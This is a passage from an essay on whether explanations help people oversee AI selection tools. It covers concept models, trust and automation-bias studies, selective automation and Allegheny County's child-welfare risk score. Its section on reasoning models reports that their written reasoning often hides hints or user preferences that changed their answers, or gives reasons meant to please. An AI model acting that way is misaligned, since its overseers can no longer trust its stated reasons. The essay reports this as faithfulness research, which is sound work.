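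Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to them will often predict badly. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if people can still correct the concepts and get better predictions. That standard is sensible for a radiologist working with the model on one image, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know why a building was left off a list, since the real reason may be information that leaked into a concept with a different name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a model's reasoning when its concepts are incomplete, but points out that this is true with or without leakage.

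### Elton's proposal

Elton doubts that simple models can replace large neural networks for complex data such as medical images. His proposal draws on how people trust each other. We cannot inspect another person's brain, but we accept their explanation if we believe it matches how they really decided. He proposes that a model should output a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each, and have a "warning light" for items unlike the data it learned from.

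One way to build the warning is to draw a boundary around the training examples and flag anything outside it. A fire-risk model trained on homes and offices would warn the department when it scored a grain silo. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for selection, because it also works on items with low scores. The department could visit every flagged building, whatever its score. The warning would still miss the buildings with batteries in their basements if the records don't mention batteries, because those buildings would look like any others.

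Elton's main example is software that examines lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Two research groups built networks that predict whether a nodule is cancerous and also rate features doctors look for, such as how round it is or whether it has spiky edges. Both groups presented the ratings as explanations of the diagnosis. But the diagnosis and the ratings come from separate branches of the network, and Elton objects that neither group showed that the two were related.

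He proposes to check this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

MI(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

It is zero when the quantities are independent. Elton applies it to the last layer that the branches share. For each number Lᵢ in that layer, he multiplies its mutual information with the diagnosis D by its mutual information with the feature A, then adds up the results:

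R(A) = Σ MI(Lᵢ,D) × MI(Lᵢ,A)

A high score means that the diagnosis and the feature are related to the same parts of the network, not that the feature influenced the diagnosis. Suppose that 50 of 100 nodules are large and 50 are small, and that one number in the shared layer records size. The network calls every large nodule both cancerous and spiky, and every small one neither. Size then has a mutual information of 1 bit with each output, the maximum for two yes-or-no quantities, so the relatedness score is 1 × 1 = 1. But the diagnosis depends entirely on size. If the software reports "cancer, because of the spiky edges", the explanation is false even though it gets the highest possible score.

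Changing the rating from "spiky" to "smooth" would have no effect on the diagnosis, which would show that the diagnosis does not depend on the rating. Koh and colleagues make this point about networks that predict concepts and outputs in separate branches. Elton warns that his measure does not track how information flows through the network. He also suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the ratings alone. If it does worse than the original, the original must be using information other than the ratings. If it does equally well, that proves little, because two models can be equally accurate and work in different ways.

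Models that explain their decisions about text have a similar gap. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) built *SELFEXPLAIN*, a classifier that picks out the most influential phrases in a text and retrieves related phrases from its training data. For a restaurant review, it might select "the good soup" and retrieve "great food". They tested the explanations by training a second classifier to judge whether a text was positive or negative from the selected phrases alone. It was right 84% of the time, and 90% when it had the full text. The phrases therefore contained most of the information needed for the decision, but *SELFEXPLAIN* could have reached its decision some other way.

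### Reasons in words

A large language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. It may write out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought") or give a reason afterwards. In either case, the design does not guarantee that the words match the calculation that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such explanations come from genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that a model may offer a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to say what pleases the user.

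Readers may not notice when a model's explanation is false. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people saw a language model's suggestions one at a time and trusted those with deliberately false explanations about as much as the rest.

Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by adding a cue to a question. Suppose a model chooses B on a chemistry question with four possible answers. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the explanation gives only chemistry that leads to C, it omits the probable reason for the switch.

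*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggestions of this kind systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, so some of that reasoning had little effect on the answers.

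In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a planted hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of honesty.

Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. Young gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The maker and the training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

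These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether an answer acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about what the user believed, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress mention of it. Final answers are usually much shorter, so some of the gap may come from summarising. Either way, a lawyer who reads only a short rationale could miss an influence that the full reasoning would have revealed.

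The latest test, from August 2026, is closer to how AI agents work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences and checked whether the models tailored their answers to match them. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence of the user's politics comes either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email search. This evidence is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as the emails themselves.

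Gema and colleagues used a stricter standard than Young, requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also met it less often with raw material than with a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

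The share of answers that follow a preference without disclosing it depends on how often the model follows the preference and how often it discloses doing so. If a model follows the preference in 50% of cases and discloses this in 60% of those, it follows the preference without disclosure in 50% × 40% = 20% of all cases. Across the 15 models, answers followed the preference roughly half the time.

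This matters for selection because an agent that fetches its own case files receives raw material through a tool, and the models were least open about tailoring their answers under that combination. However, the experiment asked for opinions, and an agent that sorts claims or documents might behave differently. Both 2026 studies also tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they do not show how faithful the explanations are from the closed models in many commercial products.

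A model can pass a planted-cue test and still give unfaithful explanations. The test shows whether the model mentions an influence that the researchers chose, but the model's decisions may also depend on influences they didn't plant.

### What explanations leave out

Even if the explanations from the fire department's model were perfectly faithful, someone who read them for all 10,000 buildings would know exactly why each building got its score, but not how many dangerous buildings the list left out.

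If the city with 100 hazards and the city with 300 had identical records, the model would give every building the same score and explanation in both, although its recall would be far lower in the second. She could not tell from the explanations which city she was in, because they depend only on the records and the model, while recall also depends on which buildings are actually dangerous.

An experienced inspector could spot the problem, because she knows that batteries in basements cause fires and would notice that no explanation ever mentions them. That would be a valuable discovery, but it would come from her own knowledge, and she still wouldn't know whether the city had five such basements or 200.

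So understanding how a model reasons can justify trusting it to apply sensible criteria, but sensible criteria can still miss most of the hazards.

### What explanations can do

Explanations are better at exposing a wrong criterion. In the block of flats, the sprinklers lowered the score by 0.20. An inspector who knows the sprinklers have no water supply can set their value to zero, which raises the score to 0.53, so the building is inspected. She may also discover that the city records which buildings have sprinklers but not whether they work. The explanation would then have helped her find an error that could affect every building with sprinklers.

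Even an unreliable explanation can be useful. If a language model writes that it rejected a document because the sender was a junior employee, a lawyer checking its work has good reason to investigate, even if the model doesn't usually report its reasons. But she should not conclude that seniority played no part just because the model never mentions it.

An explanation can also help someone challenge a decision. If a city uses an explainable model to choose which benefit claims to investigate, as Amsterdam tried to do, a claimant could point out an error in the facts about her and ask for a new score. This only works if the explanation is faithful, because disproving a reason that played no part in the decision won't change the result. Explanations are also more useful to people who know that software has made a decision about them. The tenants in the block of flats, for example, would have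 had to ask why no inspector had come.

Finally, explanations can help a department decide where to look for hazards the model missed. Suppose that in the city with 300 hazards, 600 buildings fell below the threshold only because they had sprinklers. The department visits 60 of them at random and finds hazards in six, which suggests about 60 hazards in the group. Since the department found 90 using the list, recall is probably no higher than 90 out of 150, or 60%, and any hazards in the other unselected buildings would lower it further. In a random sample of 60 from all 9,000 unselected buildings, the department could expect to find only one or two hazards.

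The department should still visit some buildings chosen at random from the rest. It learns nothing from the 60 visits about batteries in buildings without sprinklers, and if the explanations are unfaithful, it may have picked the wrong group to check.

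## Whether explanations help people know when to rely on the machine

An explanation helps people if it leads them to follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers often measure something easier, such as how much people say they trust the system or how often they agree with it, but both can rise without any improvement in people's judgement.

Suppose a program recommends visiting or skipping each of 100 buildings, and an inspector makes the final decisions. The program is right about 80 and wrong about 20. The table gives three invented results.

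| | Follows it when right (of 80) | Follows it when wrong (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanations that make her more trusting | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Explanations that help her judge | 72 | 6 | 86 |

In the second row she makes more correct decisions, but only because she defers more to a program that is usually right. She overrules 4 of its 20 errors instead of 10, and she would have made 80 correct decisions by following every recommendation. In the third row she can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and she does better than the program.

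Experiments before 2025 often produced results like those in the second row. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on law-school admission test questions and on whether reviews were positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and accuracy was no better than when people saw only the system's confidence.

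Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out themselves. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is correct.

If they are right, explanations should help more with selected items than with unselected ones. When software marks a 40-page contract as relevant and quotes a clause about pricing, a lawyer can check the clause in a minute. When it marks the contract as irrelevant on the grounds that nothing in it concerns pricing, she has to read all 40 pages to be sure. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but a low score gives him no particular place to check.

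### Trust ratings

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) studied trust among 263 people with no medical training. Participants read about emergencies and decided which casualty to treat. They then saw what a simulated decision-maker had chosen in a similar emergency and rated how much they trusted it. One group saw an explanation of the decision-maker's choice, another could press a button to see the explanation, and a third got none.

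Agreement with the decision-maker affected trust more than explanations did. When the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The odds for participants without explanations were 0.64 times those of the group with the button, but that difference could be due to chance. Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference compared with the button.

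The paper's estimates suggest that explanations had a greater effect on people who disagreed with the decision-maker than on people who already agreed, although its abstract reports the opposite. Compared with having the button, going without explanations reduced the odds of a higher rating by 36% among people who disagreed and by only about 10% among people who agreed. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

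Even a clear increase in trust would not have shown that explanations help people know when to rely on the system. The study belongs to an American defence research programme on decisions where experts disagree and there is no right answer, so nobody could say whether a participant's trust was deserved. If people mainly trust systems that choose as they do, they may also trust a system that repeats their mistakes.

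People also don't hand over a task just because they trust the system. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports an online study in which 56 people from an Italian technical university watched short videos of everyday activities. Participants answered a question about the order of events, then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would refuse AI help, use it but check the result, or leave the task entirely to the system.

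Participants gave a trust rating of 3 or 4 in 217 of 392 trials. In 146 of those they still wanted to check the result, and in 26 they wanted no AI help, so they kept control in 79% of the high-trust trials. Trust did affect their choices, because people were much more willing to delegate on tasks where their trust was above their own average. But a manager who saw only the trust ratings would have greatly overestimated how much people wanted to delegate.

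However, participants were only stating an intention, and saying you will check something takes less time than checking it. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation also rose by about 22% with each new task, although trust showed no similar trend. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether people were getting tired, learning the task or growing comfortable with the system. Any of these could also happen to an inspector working through a long list.

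Half of the participants also received an editable diagram of the objects and events behind the answer. Sixteen of these 28 people changed or deleted something in it, so most of them did not ignore it. People with the diagram were more willing to delegate, but this finding is tentative because the groups were small and the researchers did not assign people purely at random. Their delegation matched their trust no better than that of people without the diagram. This is weak evidence about whether the diagram helped them know when to rely on the machine, because someone can trust a wrong answer and delegate accordingly.

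### What quiz teams listened to

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, came closer to testing this by observing experienced quiz players at two tournaments. Nine teams, of 23 players in total, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of each game, the players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 questions, the teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards.

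One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The table covers 682 revisions where the team had a real choice and at least one available answer was correct.

| Reason for the choice | Share of revisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both AI teammates gave the same answer | 55.0% | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 33.9% | 90.9% |
| An AI teammate's explanation | 4.4% | 83.3% |
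| No clear reason | 3.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI teammate's reputation | 1.9% | 69.2% |
| Confidence scores | 1.6% | 54.5% |

Explanations were the deciding factor in about 30 of the 682 revisions, or 9.8% of those left after excluding cases where the team adopted an answer that both AI teammates shared. Their influence may be larger, since a player may have recognised an answer as correct after reading an explanation and credited her own knowledge. The table also excludes cases where an explanation persuaded a team to keep its answer. The perfect score for agreement is inflated because Gor and colleagues left out cases where the players and both AI teammates were all wrong.

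They also examined which features of an explanation were associated with its being correct and which with players choosing it. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question, although these were weak signs of a correct answer. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question, as rated by another AI model, was more likely to be correct, but players hardly responded to this. Citing specific clues from the question was one of the few features associated with both correctness and players' choices. That fits Fok and Weld's account, because a player can check a cited clue against the question.

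The teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers counted. But in most of the cases counted, at least one AI teammate had agreed with them. When neither AI teammate agreed, the teams gave up a correct answer in 8 of 62 cases, or 13%.

An AI teammate's agreement could also lead a team to keep a wrong answer. In 31 cases, the team and one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer while the other AI teammate gave the right one. The team failed to switch in 20 of them. When no AI teammate supported the wrong answer, teams failed to adopt an available correct one only 2% of the time. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour on a low-scoring mammogram is in a similar position, because the score seems to confirm that there is no tumour.

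This was an observational study, and the AI teammates with better explanations may also have had easier questions. The players had good reason to pay attention, since they were competing and had prepared for years.

### Automation bias in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

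| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole image each time, and rating such images was their job, yet even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how many they would have rated correctly on their own. But it is hard to believe that inexperienced radiologists would have rated only one in five of the wrongly labeled mammograms correctly if they had seen no suggestion.

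A human reader can make a selection system safe by catching its mistakes only if her judgement is at least partly independent of the software. One way to protect that independence is to have her record her opinion before she sees the output, as the quiz teams did. This takes extra time on every item, however, and organisations usually buy such software to save time.

### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

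Another approach is to stop asking people to check the cases where they add least. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by having participants judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

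In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the model's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the model, but the differences were large at particular probabilities. The researchers estimated V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the model's probability is x. Someone who simply follows the model is right with probability x when x is above one half, and 1 − x when it is below. The table compares V(x) with the accuracy of following the model at three values of x.

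| Probability shown | Following the model | Participants' own decisions, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the model when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. Yet unlike the radiologists, they still followed the model too little.

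The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' distrust of the model would have added only 0.1. By contrast, in an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues discuss, professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI system but judged their own information roughly correctly.

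Under the best policy, the model decides alone wherever following it beats V(x), and people decide the rest. Here, the model would decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. A second experiment compared this policy with several others.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the model's probabilities | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
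| The model when confident, people without its probabilities otherwise | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, people with its probabilities otherwise | 74.9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements between the model and people. Once the model had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities on the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The experiment didn't include written explanations, so they might still have been useful. But it suggests that they would need to help people with the uncertain cases, where the model can barely predict the answer.

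Applying this rule directly to fires or cancers would be a mistake, because the rule treats all errors as equally bad. Take 1,000 buildings that each have a 2% chance of a serious hazard. A program that declares them all safe is right about 980 and misses 20 hazards. An inspector who finds 15 of the hazards but wrongly condemns 45 safe buildings is right about 950. If accuracy were the only goal, the department should leave these buildings to the program, even though it would find none of the hazards. The method can accommodate other goals. If the department counted a missed hazard as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the inspector would do much better than the program, but somebody has to choose that number.

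Selective automation also makes it harder to notice when the model's confidence is no longer justified. Agarwal and colleagues had the correct label for every statement, including those the model decided alone. An organisation that automates the cases where the model is confident would have to keep checking a sample of them to learn whether statements rated 95% likely to be true are still true 95% of the time.

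Better models leave people with less to add. Agarwal and colleagues project that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, would score 86.4% alone and 86.7% under the best division of work between it and people, with people still deciding 13.9% of the statements. The projection assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since the researchers checked 20 and found the official label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

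### Understanding the reasons or testing the record

These experiments give little support to the idea that a busy reader can judge each output by its explanation. An organisation could instead rely on evidence of how often the system is right. The philosopher Alex John London defends this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because they had good evidence that it was effective. London adds that medicine has a long history of plausible theories that supported harmful treatments. He would restrict each AI system to the tasks on which researchers have tested its accuracy.

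In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly argue that a doctor can have good grounds for believing an opaque system's output if the process behind it is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes technical testing, expert scrutiny and a history of successes and failures. Explaining the system with a second algorithm still requires such evidence, because someone then has to show that the second algorithm is reliable. They add that a justified belief about a diagnosis does not by itself determine what the doctor should do for the patient.

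When an AI system selects what people examine first, its track record is a more promising basis for trust than its explanations, as long as the record covers the items it did not select. The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI provides such a record for one version of the software and one way of using it.

People can make good use of an AI's track record if they see it. In another part of the quiz tournaments, AI teammates could answer without consulting the players, and the players could mute them. Gor and colleagues found that recent accuracy most strongly influenced the decision to mute. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, though usually later than would have been best. The teams were told whether each of those answers was right, but an inspector doesn't learn about the hazards in buildings she never visits.

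A record of past performance may give no warning when conditions change. Understanding how a system reasons can help, as it did for the inspector who noticed that none of the explanations mentioned batteries. Experts with time to look for patterns are probably better suited to that kind of review than a reader who has a minute for each item.

Sometimes a useful explanation may be out of reach altogether. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, set out a mathematical model in which explanation can fail even between two honest, rational parties who want it to succeed. The explainer must connect an unfamiliar idea to a concept that the listener already knows, but neither party knows which concepts they share. The explainer tries them one at a time. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, finding a shared one takes on average

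N / (K + 1)

attempts in the simplest version. With 100 concepts, of which four are shared, that is 20 attempts. With only one shared, it is 50.

Each attempt at an explanation takes time, and each failure makes it less likely that the doctor and the system share many starting points. Suppose the odds are even, on the available evidence, that they share 20 of 100 possible starting points or none. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the next attempt has about a 2% chance, and if the time each attempt takes is worth 5% as much as the explanation, they should stop. Stopping is the right decision on that evidence even if they do share 20 starting points.

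Truong and colleagues conclude that people must rely on trust when no explanation is available, but they consider it a poor substitute because someone who merely trusts an answer cannot adapt it to new circumstances. They also worry that people will trust language models because of explanations that sound convincing but are spurious. Truong and colleagues establish that an explanation can be unavailable, but not that trust is then warranted. The doctor could still ask for the system's test results and decline to use it if there are none.

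The people the system makes decisions about have the most serious objection to relying on a record. Suppose a welfare office investigates a woman because software selected her claim, and tells her only that 60% of the claims the software selects contain errors. She may be certain that hers has no errors, but she has nothing specific to dispute. A faithful explanation would at least give her a fact to correct. The aspirin comparison is weaker here too, because a patient takes aspirin for her own benefit and can stop if it doesn't help.

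An investigation may clear someone the software selected, but by then she has already spent weeks producing documents, and the office may have withheld her payments. The office could have a person review each selection and write down the grounds before contacting anyone. That would give her a stated reason to dispute, although the reviewer might just find a plausible reason for whatever the software chose.

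## Child-protection calls: staff who work with a risk score

When someone reports a neglected child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener recommends whether an investigator should visit the family. Since August 2016, the screener has also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score helps select which families the county investigates, but the screener hears about every family, whatever its score, and so can correct the tool's misses. The fire inspectors could not do this because they never saw the buildings that their software left out.

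State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, such as a beating. Screeners decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which make up about four-fifths of the total and mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. The county investigates a little under half of these.

### From a phone call to a number

The screener writes down what the caller says, looks up the family in the county's linked records and forms a recommendation. She runs the tool only after that, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Her report and the score go to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

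The model uses birth records and records of past contact with child protection, courts, the jail and other county systems. It does not use race. The first version also used receipt of public benefits, but the county dropped this from the second. The records still cover some families more fully than others, because therapy that parents pay for privately does not appear in the county's behavioural health data.

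For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts this into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score among the children, so a household with more children has more chances of a high score. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so this rule may widen the racial gap in scores. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed whichever of the two scores was higher.

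On its page about the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". That description is loose, because the score estimates the likelihood of removal, which investigators and judges decide. A child can suffer harm without being removed, or be removed when support would have been enough.

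If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves dropping the report. For low scores in households without young children, a low-risk notice recommends against investigating, but staff can still investigate without approval. Investigators never see the score.

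The county still uses the tool, and the model appears to have changed little in recent years. Rittenhouse and colleagues, writing in July 2026, treat the third version, in use since July 2019, as the latest. *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme to pilot similar tools elsewhere.

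### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete records. Most displayed scores were correct or close to it, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analyses 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and checked whether staff decisions followed those or the displayed scores.

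| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, before and after the launch | About 45% |
| Those the tool would have flagged, before the launch | 58% |
| Those the tool should have flagged, after the launch | 71% |
| Those it did flag | 66% |
| Those it flagged by mistake | 57% |

The tool changed which families the county investigated but not how many, presumably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. Staff dropped 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at finding the false flags. They still sent investigators to most of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those families probably had correct scores just under the cutoff, and staff might have chosen to investigate them even without a flag.

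Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who could not see any score, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the underestimated group, compared with 15% of those they visited in the other group. The staff did far better than the radiologists did when researchers gave them wrong ratings for mammograms.

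De-Arteaga and colleagues offer plausible reasons. The staff could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Screeners who have joined since 2016 have never worked without a score, and nobody knows whether they would do as well.

The fault was also unusually easy to catch. When the tool overlooked an earlier removal, the screener could find that removal in the file. If the tool had read every record correctly but given some too much weight, nothing in the file would have contradicted it. The study mostly measures staff against the corrected score, so it shows that they could recover the information a working tool would have given them, but it provides less evidence about cases where a working tool is wrong.

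### Racial gaps with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, investigating every report that scored 15 or more. In the original paper, the tool alone would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's decisions was 9 points.

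The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and gave them a new set. They reran all their analyses on it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), with the results below.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
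| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap between the tool and the staff remained after the correction. The comparison is a little uneven because the tool alone would have investigated more children of both races than the staff did, and a different cutoff would change the gap. But in the original data, the tool's decisions were more unequal than the staff's at every cutoff the researchers tried.

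Stapleton and colleagues also no longer draw any conclusion about whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if neither happened. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%.

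To find out why staff disagreed with the tool, the researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. The staff said they considered the whole situation, including what the caller had alleged, and made allowances for the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a co-author's account of the study, quotes one who thought that a decade-old prison term had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Staff also wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the model predicts a court order up to two years away. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring staff on how well they predict that order to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

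More recent evidence suggests that such scores may not change many decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away by saying that the algorithm relied on old data and did not take account of context, and they rarely changed their decision. They did not object in principle to using a score. Caseworkers show good judgement when they use these arguments to reject a wrong score, but they can also use them to dismiss a correct one.

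Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's tool-only policy is theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare decisions before and after the tool's launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Introducing the tool reduced that gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or roughly half.

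Both changes were concentrated among high-scoring reports, where investigation is the default. That makes sense if staff had previously been more willing to skip a visit to a white family with a worrying history. The estimate assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, and trends before the launch support that assumption. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool.

### The county's evaluations and its critics

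The county commissioned Hornby Zeller Associates to study how its office introduced the tool, and a Stanford team to measure the effects. In the Stanford team's first report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose for the children the county investigated and may have fallen slightly for those it did not. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened.

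The second evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), high-scoring children became substantially more likely to get an investigation and low-scoring children less likely. New reports about the same children became less common, except in the highest-risk group.

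Removals after an investigation also fell. The county attributes this to better screening, but it could also suggest worse screening. The model predicts removals, so if it had directed investigators to the right families, a larger share of investigations should have ended in removal. The county's explanation holds only if investigations also became better at preventing removals. The share of investigated children whose families got an open case fell by 20%, probably because of some other change in policy, since it fell almost as much for abuse reports, where the tool has no influence. Otherwise, this drop would count against the tool by the first evaluation's standard. The pandemic also covered most of the later period.

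In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians, argued in a critique called *The Devil is in the Details* that the tool's design contains value judgements. According to the AI Incident Database (*Incident 502*), their analysis found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents.

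The county says that the tool supports staff and does not replace their judgement. Its summary also cites three studies that found narrower racial gaps after such a tool was introduced, including the county's own evaluation and an earlier version of Rittenhouse's paper, which the county calls independent. The summary reports that the tool eliminated 100% of the gap in removals and reduced the gap in investigations by 32%, but according to its notes, neither result was statistically significant.

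The two sides are partly making different comparisons. The ACLU compares Black families with white families under the tool, and the county compares the gap under the tool with the gap before it. Black families can get higher scores even while staff who see those scores treat the two groups more alike than before. Deciding whether to switch the tool off requires the county's comparison. The ACLU's matters more if the question is whether to let the tool choose without staff. The studies of racial disparities do not address the complaint about disability.

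### The families nobody investigates

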